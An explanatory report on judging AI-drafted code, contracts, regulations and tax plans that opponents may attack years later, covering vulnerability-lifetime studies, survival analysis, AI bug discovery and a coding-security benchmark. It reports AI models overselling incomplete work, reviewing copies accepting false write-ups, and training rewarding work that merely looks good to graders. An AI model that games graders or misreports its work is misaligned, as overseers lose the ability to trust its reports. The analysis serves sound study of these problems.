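# Judging AI outputs that opponents will attack later

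## Outputs that an opponent will examine later

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft computer programs, contracts, regulations and tax plans. People who commission such a text usually judge it when it is delivered, by whether the program passes its tests or the client signs. But someone who would gain by defeating the text may start looking for weaknesses years after it is finished. To judge the work well, a reviewer has to predict how it will hold up against that person, and a good first impression is only weak evidence that it will.

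### From draft to verdict

A model writes an output, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, scores it, if only by approving it. Later, a *hostile reader* searches the output. A hostile reader is anyone with a reason to find an input that breaks a program or an interpretation that defeats a text, including an honest tax inspector as well as a thief. An *adjudicator* then decides whether the attack succeeds. For a program, the adjudicator is the computer that runs it, and for a contract, it is usually a court.

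Kingsland, Georgia, has gone through the first two stages. In December 2025 the city manager, Lee Spell, gave ChatGPT data-centre rules that officials in another county had proposed and asked for a Kingsland version, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member, who did not know who had written it, called it "really good work". Nobody voting that day stood to gain from a gap in the noise limits, but a developer planning a loud data centre would, and a neighbour trying to stop one might.

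A reviewer must check the whole text in limited time and guess which circumstances will matter, while an opponent already knows the circumstances, can spend months on one sentence, and needs to succeed only once. Russia's government bonds traded at or above face value until early 2022, and investors paid little attention to the contract terms. After Russia invaded Ukraine and Western sanctions made a default certain, readers went back to the contracts and found more than half a dozen troublesome provisions, as the law professors Scott, Choi and Gulati recount in *Contractual Landmines* (2024). They use *landmine* to mean contract wording that goes unnoticed until one side uses it as leverage in a dispute.

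Opponents' tools also improve while the text stays the same. AI systems have already found software bugs that human readers missed for decades.

The delay between review and verdict also affects training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A court ruling nine years from now cannot serve as the reward in a training run that ends next month, so the grader has to score each attempt on the evidence available at the time. A model can learn to produce work that looks good to the grader faster than it learns to do the task well.

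Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes this pattern on tasks that are hard to check. The models oversold incomplete work, and a second copy of the model reviewing that work sometimes accepted a write-up of something the first copy had not achieved. The essay attributes this mostly to how developers grade such tasks. Its evidence comes mainly from one researcher's demanding use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The researcher thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year, but was more pessimistic about tasks on which human experts often disagree, and much legal drafting is like that.

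Developers and users can try to find an output's faults before an opponent does. In *red-teaming*, people or models attack an output before anyone relies on it. A *critic* is a person or model with the narrower job of finding faults, whether or not they can demonstrate a working attack. How well either method works depends partly on whether checking a text is easier than writing it, which researchers dispute.

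### Average and worst case

Let *x* stand for one input to a program, or for one situation or reading that might arise under a legal text, and let *L(x)* be the loss that the output causes in that case. Two quantities then matter:

- average-case loss = E[*L(x)*], the mean over the cases that turn up in ordinary use;
- worst-case loss = max *L(x)*, the largest loss over all the cases that an opponent can find.

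A reviewer who tries a sample of ordinary cases estimates the average. An opponent does not sample. The opponent chooses *x*.

Suppose a lender has two drafts of a loan agreement, and 1,000 equally likely situations could arise under either one. Draft A works in 999 of them, but in the remaining one the borrower escapes a debt of $5 million. Draft B costs the lender $100,000 in each of 100 situations. Draft A does better on average, losing $5,000 to Draft B's $10,000, and it also goes wrong far less often. But if the borrower can bring about whichever situation pays them most, the lender loses $5 million under Draft A and $100,000 under Draft B.

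The lender would probably not find the fault in Draft A through spot checks. A reviewer who tests 20 of the 1,000 situations at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and about an 88% chance of finding at least one fault in Draft B. Draft A will nearly always get a perfect score. If a developer used these scores as rewards, training would push the model towards agreements like Draft A.

When opponents will examine an output, the flaw that matters is the worst one anyone finds. A program may fail badly on an input that no one ever tries, and its owner will never know. An output can therefore have flaws as long as opponents don't find them, but they will search longer when the output is worth more. They will spend longer on a contract worth billions than on a garage lease, for example. Average quality is still a sensible measure for texts that nobody has a motive to attack, such as a meeting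 summary.

An attack on a legal text can pay without a court ruling. A lawyer who has found several possible readings will weigh the chance that a court accepts each one against the money it would bring, and even an unlikely reading may be worth threatening to use if the claim is very large. Most disputes over government bonds settle, so Scott and colleagues count wording as a landmine once a party has used it to press for a better price in negotiations, whether or not a judge ever rules on it.

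### Four kinds of output compared

A flaw in code can be confirmed almost instantly once someone finds it, but finding it can take years. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The average bug lasted 2.1 years, the median 0.7 years and the longest 20.7 years, and these are only the bugs that somebody eventually found. Most were probably of little use to an attacker. Only 158 of the records have a number from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break a program's security.

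| Output | Who attacks | Who decides | How long the verdict usually takes | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Criminals, rival traders, security researchers | The computer that runs it | Seconds once someone has the right input; finding it takes months or years (average 2.1 years for the Linux bugs that Qu traced) | Usually, by a patch; stolen money or data may be gone |
| Contracts | The other party, or investors who bought into the deal | A court or arbitrator, unless the parties settle | Years, often when one side can no longer pay | Only with the other side's consent |
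| Regulations | Companies that must obey the rule, campaign groups | A court | Months or years after adoption; some defects surface decades later | Yes, but the agency or legislature must go through its procedure again |
| Tax plans | The tax authority | The tax authority, then a court if the taxpayer appeals | Usually several years after the tax return | For future years; past transactions stand |

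Software maintainers can ship a patch within days of learning about a flaw, though Qu found that a first patch often fixes only part of it. Contracts are harder to fix because neither side can change the wording alone. In the bond market, lawyers also build each new contract from older ones, so a bad term spreads. They kept copying the *pari passu* clause, an obscure promise about equal ranking among debts, for years after creditors had used it to force a multibillion-dollar settlement from Argentina.

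Legislation can be slower still. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, note that law has no equivalent of automated software tests and that fixing a legal flaw often requires a lengthy legislative process. Their main example is a rule in Australia's constitution that has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. People didn't grasp its full effect until 2017. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and sorting out the consequences took about 18 months.

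A regulation can also fail because of the way an agency made it. American federal agencies must base their rules on reasoned decision-making, so an opponent can attack a rule's reasoning without disputing its wording. This is awkward for agencies that want AI to save time. ProPublica reported that the general counsel of the US Department of Transportation told colleagues they did not even need a very good rule, only one that was "good enough", and that Google's Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes. After a demonstration, one employee thought that staff would only be proofreading.

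*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a larger proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions that involved AI. These are predictions about litigation, and they provide little evidence of how often AI-drafted rules will lose in court.

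The timetable for challenging tax plans is more regular. In the United States, the tax authority ordinarily has three years after a taxpayer files a return to demand more tax. It has longer if the return leaves out a large amount of income, and there is no limit in cases of fraud. An adviser who learns that a plan does not work can change it for next year, but the sale or loan at the centre of last year's plan has already happened.

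### Literal execution and reading for purpose

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or text is supposed to do. A computer executes code literally, regardless of the specification, including any instruction that departs from what the programmer intended. A court may consider a clause's context or purpose, and it does so with hindsight. This can prevent a badly drafted contract from producing an absurd result, but it can also give a familiar clause a meaning that hardly anyone in the market had in mind.

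Computers and then a court judged the same actions by the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. In April 2023 they exploited a design flaw in MEV-Boost, software that helps assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and made about $25 million at the expense of automated trading programs. The computers' decision took 12 seconds, but the legal verdict took three and a half years. Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024, a jury deadlocked in late 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and money laundering in November 2026, as Toon reported in *Code is Law* (2026).

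Judge Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of the software's design, but found no material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The acquittal settled only whether the evidence supported these charges, not whether the law permits whatever code permits. Clarke declined to say whether the brothers had acted rightly, and noted that Ethereum had no terms of use. A court would have had more to base its decision on if the platform had written terms.

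### Mistakes, changed circumstances and planted weaknesses

A text may be exploitable because its drafter made an honest mistake, such as forgetting a case or writing something other than what they meant. A careful reviewer could find such a mistake. Bond lawyers working in haste, for example, have left important terms undefined and written clauses that conflict. More review, and more hostile review, should reduce such errors.

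Wording that was sound when it was written can also fail because the world or the law changes. A program that only trusted staff could reach becomes dangerous when the company connects it to the internet, and a tax plan fails when the legislature abolishes an exemption. Wording can also fail when it is reused in a new setting. Government bonds took terms from corporate deals, in which the debtor is not a sovereign state, and Kingsland's ordinance began as rules for a different county. Punishing a model for a change that nobody could have foreseen would teach it nothing useful, so anyone who turns late verdicts into rewards has to ask what a competent reader could have known at the time. That excuse mostly wouldn't cover the Russian bonds, because their wording had been troublesome all along, even though it was the war that gave people a reason to examine it.

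Finally, the drafter may have placed the weakness deliberately, like a backdoor in software. In bond contracts, Scott and colleagues found vague additions that give a borrowing government room to escape its obligations, and they attribute these to experienced lawyers serving their clients. Not all of these additions are tricks. Negotiators who cannot agree on a list of exceptions sometimes choose a vague phrase and leave the question to a future court. Random checks are a poor defence against a deliberate weakness, because the drafter can put it where reviewers seldom look. Guarding against one requires a reviewer who is independent of the drafter and distrusts the drafter's account of the work.

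Intent is harder to judge when an AI drafted the text. The Redwood Research essay attributes misleading write-ups to habits reinforced by training, and its author doubts that the models were intentionally sabotaging the work. Even when people draft a text, the text alone rarely shows what they intended. When Scott and colleagues asked 31 specialist lawyers where the odd clauses in government bonds came from, some described careful negotiation and others said there was hardly time to negotiate.

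## How long security flaws stay hidden

Software has much better records of its flaws than law does. Most programmers store their work in a version-control system such as git, which saves every change, or *commit*, with the author and date. When someone repairs a flaw, a researcher can search the old commits for the one that introduced it. The time between that commit and the repair is the flaw's *lifetime*.

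### Dating a flaw from its repair

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues did this for thousands of CVEs. They linked 5,914 CVEs to the commits that fixed them, across 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. The projects included Linux, the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Other people had already traced the origins of 1,171 CVEs by hand.

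For the rest, the researchers used git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed a given line. They ran it on the lines that the fix removed and on the lines around any code that it added. This usually produced several suspect commits, so they took a weighted average of the suspects' dates:

estimated date of origin = Σ *bᵢdᵢ* / Σ *bᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the date of suspect commit *i*, and *bᵢ* is the number of times the command pointed to it. If a fix removes four lines, three from 2012 and one from 2016, the estimate is 2013.

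This method is too crude to date a single flaw. Compared with the hand-traced cases, the estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of 932 days. But errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a large group, so with 100 flaws the margin of error on the average shrinks to about 176 days.

They ended up with lifetimes for 5,436 CVEs. The mean was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean differed a lot between projects: 758 days in Chromium (the code behind Google's Chrome browser), 2,602 days in OpenSSL and 3,169 days in Tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic).

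An exponential curve fits these lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them. If discovery follows such a curve, a ten-year-old flaw is as likely to be found next year as one written last month, so age alone is no reason to trust code. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that people find the flaws in a project in roughly random order. But their data include only flaws that somebody found and fixed, and the remaining ones may be harder to find.

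The average age of a vulnerability at repair also rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought it more likely that new flaws were arriving at least as fast as old ones disappeared than that programmers were introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. A shrinking backlog should have changed the shape of the curve, and the shape didn't change. More encouragingly, vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and in Chromium the gap was widening, which suggests that some old code had become fairly safe.

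Nearly all of this code came from human programmers. CVEs traced to AI-written code are still too recent to yield comparable lifetimes.

### Ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities

Qu's study of the Linux kernel is much larger and uses a simpler method. When kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a line beginning with "Fixes:" that identifies the commit that introduced it, so the person who repaired the bug has already traced its origin. Qu found that the bugs lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7, with 13.5% lasting more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

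Alexopoulos and colleagues got a much higher average for Linux, 1,733 days (4.7 years), probably mainly because they counted only CVEs, whereas most of Qu's bugs are not known vulnerabilities. Qu counted 158 records with a CVE number. That is probably too low, since Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 1,473 kernel CVEs to fixes, but even 1,473 would be only about 1% of Qu's records. Ordinary bugs often annoy honest users, who report them, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker supplies an input that no honest user would.

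The two studies also seem to disagree about whether some kinds of flaw stay hidden longer than others. In Qu's data, *race conditions*, which appear only when two operations run in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types of vulnerability within a project. They found differences when they pooled the projects, but only because some types are more common in projects where every flaw lasts a long time.

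The findings conflict less than they appear to. In the Linux part of the 2022 data, timing and coordination flaws had the longest average lifetime, at 1,905 days, compared with 1,535 for failures to check inputs, but the sample may have been too small to confirm the difference. Qu had 1,188 race conditions, enough that a gap of three years is unlikely to be chance. However, Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in the developers' messages, which left most of them unclassified. Race conditions probably do last longer in the kernel, but it is less clear whether this holds for vulnerabilities in other software.

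Some bugs last because hardly anyone creates the conditions that reveal them. A developer introduced one in the kernel's networking code in August 2006 while fixing a different bug. It slowly leaked memory and could eventually make the system hang. Other developers fixed it in August 2025. To reproduce it, one of them had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

### Bugs that are missing from the record

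Qu also grouped the bugs by the year in which they entered the kernel, and the results seem to show enormous progress:

| Year introduced | Average lifetime (years) | Bugs found so far | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 11,090 | 69% |

But people have had more than 15 years to find the bugs from 2010 and only about three and a half to find those from 2022, so no bug from 2022 can have a lifetime of ten years yet. Qu points out that the data are *right-censored*, meaning the records end before the event of interest has had time to happen. The table would show a fall in average lifetime even if developers had not become any faster.

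Qu rightly considers the last column a fairer comparison, because developers have had at least a year to find every bug in the table. But its percentages are still shares of the bugs found so far. Developers found about 7,650 of the bugs from 2022 within a year, which is 69% of the known total. If they find another 2,000 bugs from 2022 over the next decade, that share will fall to 58%.

The 0% for 2010 is almost certainly an artefact of Qu's script, which ignores fixes that lack a particular tag. Keller (2014), in *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, gave kernel developers instructions for this tag, which was then "new". Anyone who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so by the end of 2011, before the guidelines described the tag, and is unlikely to have used it. The script therefore missed the quick repairs and counted only bugs that survived until developers were using the tag. This also inflates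 the 9.9-year average.

The script also skips tags that give fewer than 12 characters of the commit's identifier. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* now specifies at least 12, but some early tags may have been shorter. The 31% figure for 2014 is doubtful for the same reasons.

The years 2018 and 2022 are easier to compare because later discoveries cannot change the number of bugs that developers found within a year. That number rose from about 6,100 in 2018 to about 7,650 in 2022, though part of the increase could come from wider use of the tag or from more new bugs.

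The records can also understate the age of the oldest bugs. Linux's git history starts in April 2005, so anything written earlier appears to begin then. Qu searched it in January 2026, 20.7 years later, and the longest-lived bug in the data had also lasted 20.7 years, so it may well be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues left out hand-traced flaws that led back to the first commit for this reason.

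### How much a quiet year proves

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics for unfinished records. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends with many patients still alive. They count each patient for as long as that patient was observed, rather than discarding the survivors or treating them as cured.

Suppose a company has delivered 100 AI-written programs, and serious flaws are found in 10 of them during their first year of use. Of the other 90, 50 are only a year old, so the company has second-year records for 40, and flaws are found in 4 of those. The risk is therefore 10% in each year, and the chance that a program gets through both years is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. The company should expect to find flaws in 19% of its programs within two years. A simple count would give 14%, which is too low because 50 of the programs haven't yet been through a second year.

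This is the *Kaplan–Meier* method. For each period, the analyst calculates the share of items still under observation that got through it, then multiplies these shares together. The method assumes that newer programs resemble older ones, which is doubtful if the company has since switched models.

It also requires a list of all the programs, including those with no known flaw. Qu could not have had one, because a bug nobody has found leaves no record. Statisticians call this *truncation*, and it is harder to correct than censoring. A company that logs every output it delivers avoids the problem.

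Unlike patients, some outputs can last for ever because they have no flaw at all. Let *p* be the share of outputs that have a flaw, and let *S(t)* be the share of flaws that are still undiscovered after time *t*. If an output has caused no trouble by then, the chance that it has a flaw is

*p* × *S(t)* / (1 − *p* + *p* × *S(t)*).

Suppose 30% of outputs are flawed and half of all flaws surface within a year. Out of 1,000 outputs, 300 have a flaw, and 150 of those flaws surface in the first year. Of the 850 outputs with no known flaw after that year, 150, or about 18%, are still flawed. A year without a surfaced flaw is therefore evidence that an output is sound, since it lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 18%, but anyone who labels all 850 outputs as sound will be wrong about 150 of them. If half of the remaining flaws surface in the second year, the chance that an output with no known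 flaw is still flawed falls to about 10%.

The absence of a reported flaw is much weaker evidence that an output is sound when flaws are found slowly. The exponential curve fitted by Alexopoulos and colleagues implies that only about 22% of vulnerabilities are found in the first year. At that rate, if 30% of outputs are flawed, an output with no reported flaw after a year still has about a 25% chance of being flawed. The true chance is probably higher, because the curve leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

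### Stronger searchers

How long a flaw stays hidden also depends on who is looking for it. Around 2016, open-source projects began widely using modern *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux to rise at first, as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to fall, but they saw neither effect.

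One possible explanation is that fuzzers kept improving and so kept finding old flaws. One researcher fuzzed Linux's USB drivers and reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017, then resumed the project and reported another batch in 2019. Two of the USB flaws with CVE numbers from 2019 had been in the code for more than 13 years.

AI models are now much better at finding vulnerabilities than the tools of 2019 were. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave software companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own code. The bugs the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library for playing and converting video.

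Alexopoulos and colleagues found that FFmpeg's vulnerabilities had an average lifetime of 1,092 days. The FFmpeg bug was already about 12 years old when they published, but they could not include it in the average because nobody knew about it.

A quiet year is better evidence that an output has no flaws when the searcher is stronger. Suppose a new model finds flaws four times as fast as the people who searched before. If half of the flaws would have survived a year of the old search, only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, would survive a year of the new one. An output that stays clean for a year under the new search has less than a 3% chance of a flaw, compared with 18% under the old. But a program that people trust because of ten quiet years under weak search may fail in its first week under strong search. The calculation also assumes that the new model is faster at finding every kind of flaw. If it can't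 find some kinds, a quiet year is no evidence that the output is free of them.

Models have kept improving since April. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that, over a few months, an unreleased model built five chains of attack against widely used software. One let an attacker run code through Chrome after a single click by the victim, and another did the same on Linux with no click.

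Cryptography is a harder test, because researchers attack cryptographic methods openly for years before anyone relies on them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected a system in use.

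On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so in a sense they are as old as the cryptography itself. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the US government's newer standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

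The statement repeats a traditional view among cryptographers, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This quiet-year argument still holds, but earlier attempts count for less once a much better attacker arrives. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, other well-equipped searchers could probably find them too, and the companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

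### From discovery to repair

After someone discovers a flaw, users remain at risk until they install a patch. Publishing the flaw immediately lets criminals exploit it before a patch is ready, but keeping it secret leaves it in place for someone else to find. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to prepare a patch (often 90 days), and then publishes the details.

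This is harder to apply to a flaw in the mathematics of cryptography, because no single maintainer can patch it and everyone who uses the method has to move to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They had expected to replace their own cryptography in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Partial disclosure also causes problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings had unsettled markets in the week before the statement.

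For open-source software, AI has made discovery so cheap that the later stages now hold things up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source projects. These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a candidate | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
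| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it after outside review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported it without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Most of the 5,087 reports Anthropic sent skipped the outside review and may include false alarms, so the table's reported flaws are not a subset of its 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic sends some findings directly because maintainers ask for them. Its OSS Scanner service, described in October in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), sends unreviewed reports to projects that have opted in. Anthropic also acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

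The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. But they count a bug as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could hardly reach the code. The 94% rate also may not apply to the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much higher total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for Project Glasswing. Much of the difference is probably because the dashboard covers only open-source software, while companies in the project also search their own code.

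Critics have focused on the bottom of the table. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic refused to release details. He found "something fishy about the data" and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The complaint about patches was fair. Six weeks later, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 27 patches for the 1,611 findings Anthropic had listed publicly.

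The dashboard now addresses part of this criticism. It defines each stage and gives the project and type of flaw for findings whose disclosure period has ended. For the others, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the text of the finding. Changing even one letter of the text would change the hash, so when Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can check that it did not alter them after posting the hash. But a hash cannot show that the bug is real, and the dashboard does not compare Mythos with other models.

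Repairs are still slow. Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%. Anthropic has also been slow to update its public records. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update its list of hashes, published on 22 May, until about the start of September.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 entries marked as fixed on that list in November, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Late record-keeping could explain the gap. VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, while the dashboard counted 230.

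The same analysis found that entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to discover them first. Some of the rise may come from Anthropic updating its labels in bulk. But if even a few hundred are independent discoveries, other people may well know about flaws that are still waiting in Anthropic's queue.

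Maintainers can also disagree with reviewers about what counts as a vulnerability. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other 6 as low severity. These reports had not gone through outside review, so they do not refute the 94.2% figure, but they show how much checking an unreviewed report can leave to volunteers.

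### How many of these flaws attackers use

A vulnerability matters most if an attacker uses it, and so far attackers have used few AI-discovered vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a Berkeley research group's wider list of AI-assisted discoveries. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks using 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the two lists, or 1.3%. Garrity concluded that AI-discovered flaws were no more likely than others to attract attackers, and that the evidence did not support the alarm about them. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic.

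Garrity compared the 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, but the two figures measure different things. VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws it first identified as exploited in the first half of 2026, including some with CVE numbers several years old, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. The 1.3% is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 cases. If the 1,061 flaws were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

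These data are right-censored too. In the full edition of the report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the CVE was published for about 30% of 495 vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing was less than three months old at the end of June, so most attacks on the flaws it uncovered, if any come, would not yet appear in the figures. Garrity acknowledges that such evidence often arrives late and marks the recent periods in one chart as incomplete. The data also omit attacks that nobody notices.

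Google's researchers are more worried. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that they found half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. These findings are compatible with VulnCheck's count, because a flaw can be very useful to an attacker who has not yet used it.

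The rate of attacks could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), most of the vulnerabilities that Google fixed in a recent Chrome update were reported internally. If Google patches a flaw before an attacker learns of it, and users install the patch, the flaw remains among the 98.7% that nobody has exploited, however dangerous it was.

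## Testing AI-written code by attacking it or proving it

AI models also make security mistakes when they write software, and some of these mistakes are already on the CVE list. Researchers can count such mistakes after the software is released. Before release, they can attack the code to find mistakes or prove that certain attacks cannot work.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab runs the Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker of vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding tools. *Vibe coding* means telling an AI tool what to build and accepting the code with little or no checking. According to the lab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the researchers start from a public security advisory and, like Alexopoulos and colleagues, use git blame to trace the fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. They then search that commit for an AI tool's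 signature, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, they use a language model to examine both commits and assess whether the AI-written change caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the tracker found 6 such vulnerabilities among those disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. About 18 more from 2025 brought the total to 74, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* gives the latest total as 78, with 43 rated high or critical in severity. Its coverage ends on 24 March 2026, so the March figure may omit the last week of the month.

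The true number is almost certainly higher. Programmers can delete an AI tool's signature, and some tools, including the inline suggestions in GitHub Copilot, never leave one. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers relied heavily on AI tools but removed most of the traces, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how many of OpenClaw's other flaws came from AI, and few projects rely on AI so heavily. The tracker also needs a published fix to trace a flaw back to its source, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had one.

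Some of the 78 may be mistakes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that automatic tools struggle to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability, and its researchers accept an AI agent's answer only after further validation. Even a CVE number does not prove that a flaw exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one repository, and that these had still reached the US government's database. The Georgia Tech researchers probably avoid most such inventions because they start from actual repairs.

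Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives about 0.2%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities AI causes, because the researchers had no repair to trace for three quarters of those advisories. AI may also have written code in which they found no sign of it, as Hanqing Zhao pointed out in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

A comparison between AI and human programmers should also account for how much code each has written. Suppose AI tools made 5,000 of a project's commits and people made 95,000, with 10 vulnerabilities coming from the AI commits and 95 from the human ones. The AI tools introduced twice as many vulnerabilities per commit, even though people introduced nearly ten times as many in total. If some of the commits counted as human are really AI output without a signature, both rates are wrong.

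Estimates of that denominator have the same blind spot. *LLMVul* (2026) scanned 321,000 commits in 1,200 repositories and found signs of AI in 2.2%. Hanqing Zhao said that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026. A fair comparison would also have to match commits by age, because AI-written code is mostly newer. For the same reasons, the rise from 6 cases to 35 may reflect a larger amount of AI-written code, so it does not show that the code got worse.

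### A security benchmark, step by step

A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring, avoids the problem of the missing denominator because researchers give every model the same tasks and test everything each model produces.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced a benchmark called SusVibes. It tests coding agents, which are models that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The researchers build and score each task as follows:

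1. They choose a commit in which developers repaired a real vulnerability in an open-source Python project, and go back to the version just before the repair.
2. They delete the feature that contained the flaw and have a language model write a request for that feature.
3. The agent receives the project and the request, and writes the feature again.
4. The researchers run the project's functional tests, which check that the feature does its job.
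5. They run the security tests that the developers added when they repaired the flaw. The agent has not seen these.

A solution counts as working if it passes the functional tests, and as working and secure if it also passes the security tests. The researchers check the tests by running them on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail both sets, the old vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both sets.

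One task came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. An agent using the model Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function that checks a password against the stored record. Its version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, while the secure version always takes about the same time. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. The agent's code passed the functional tests because they checked only the answers.

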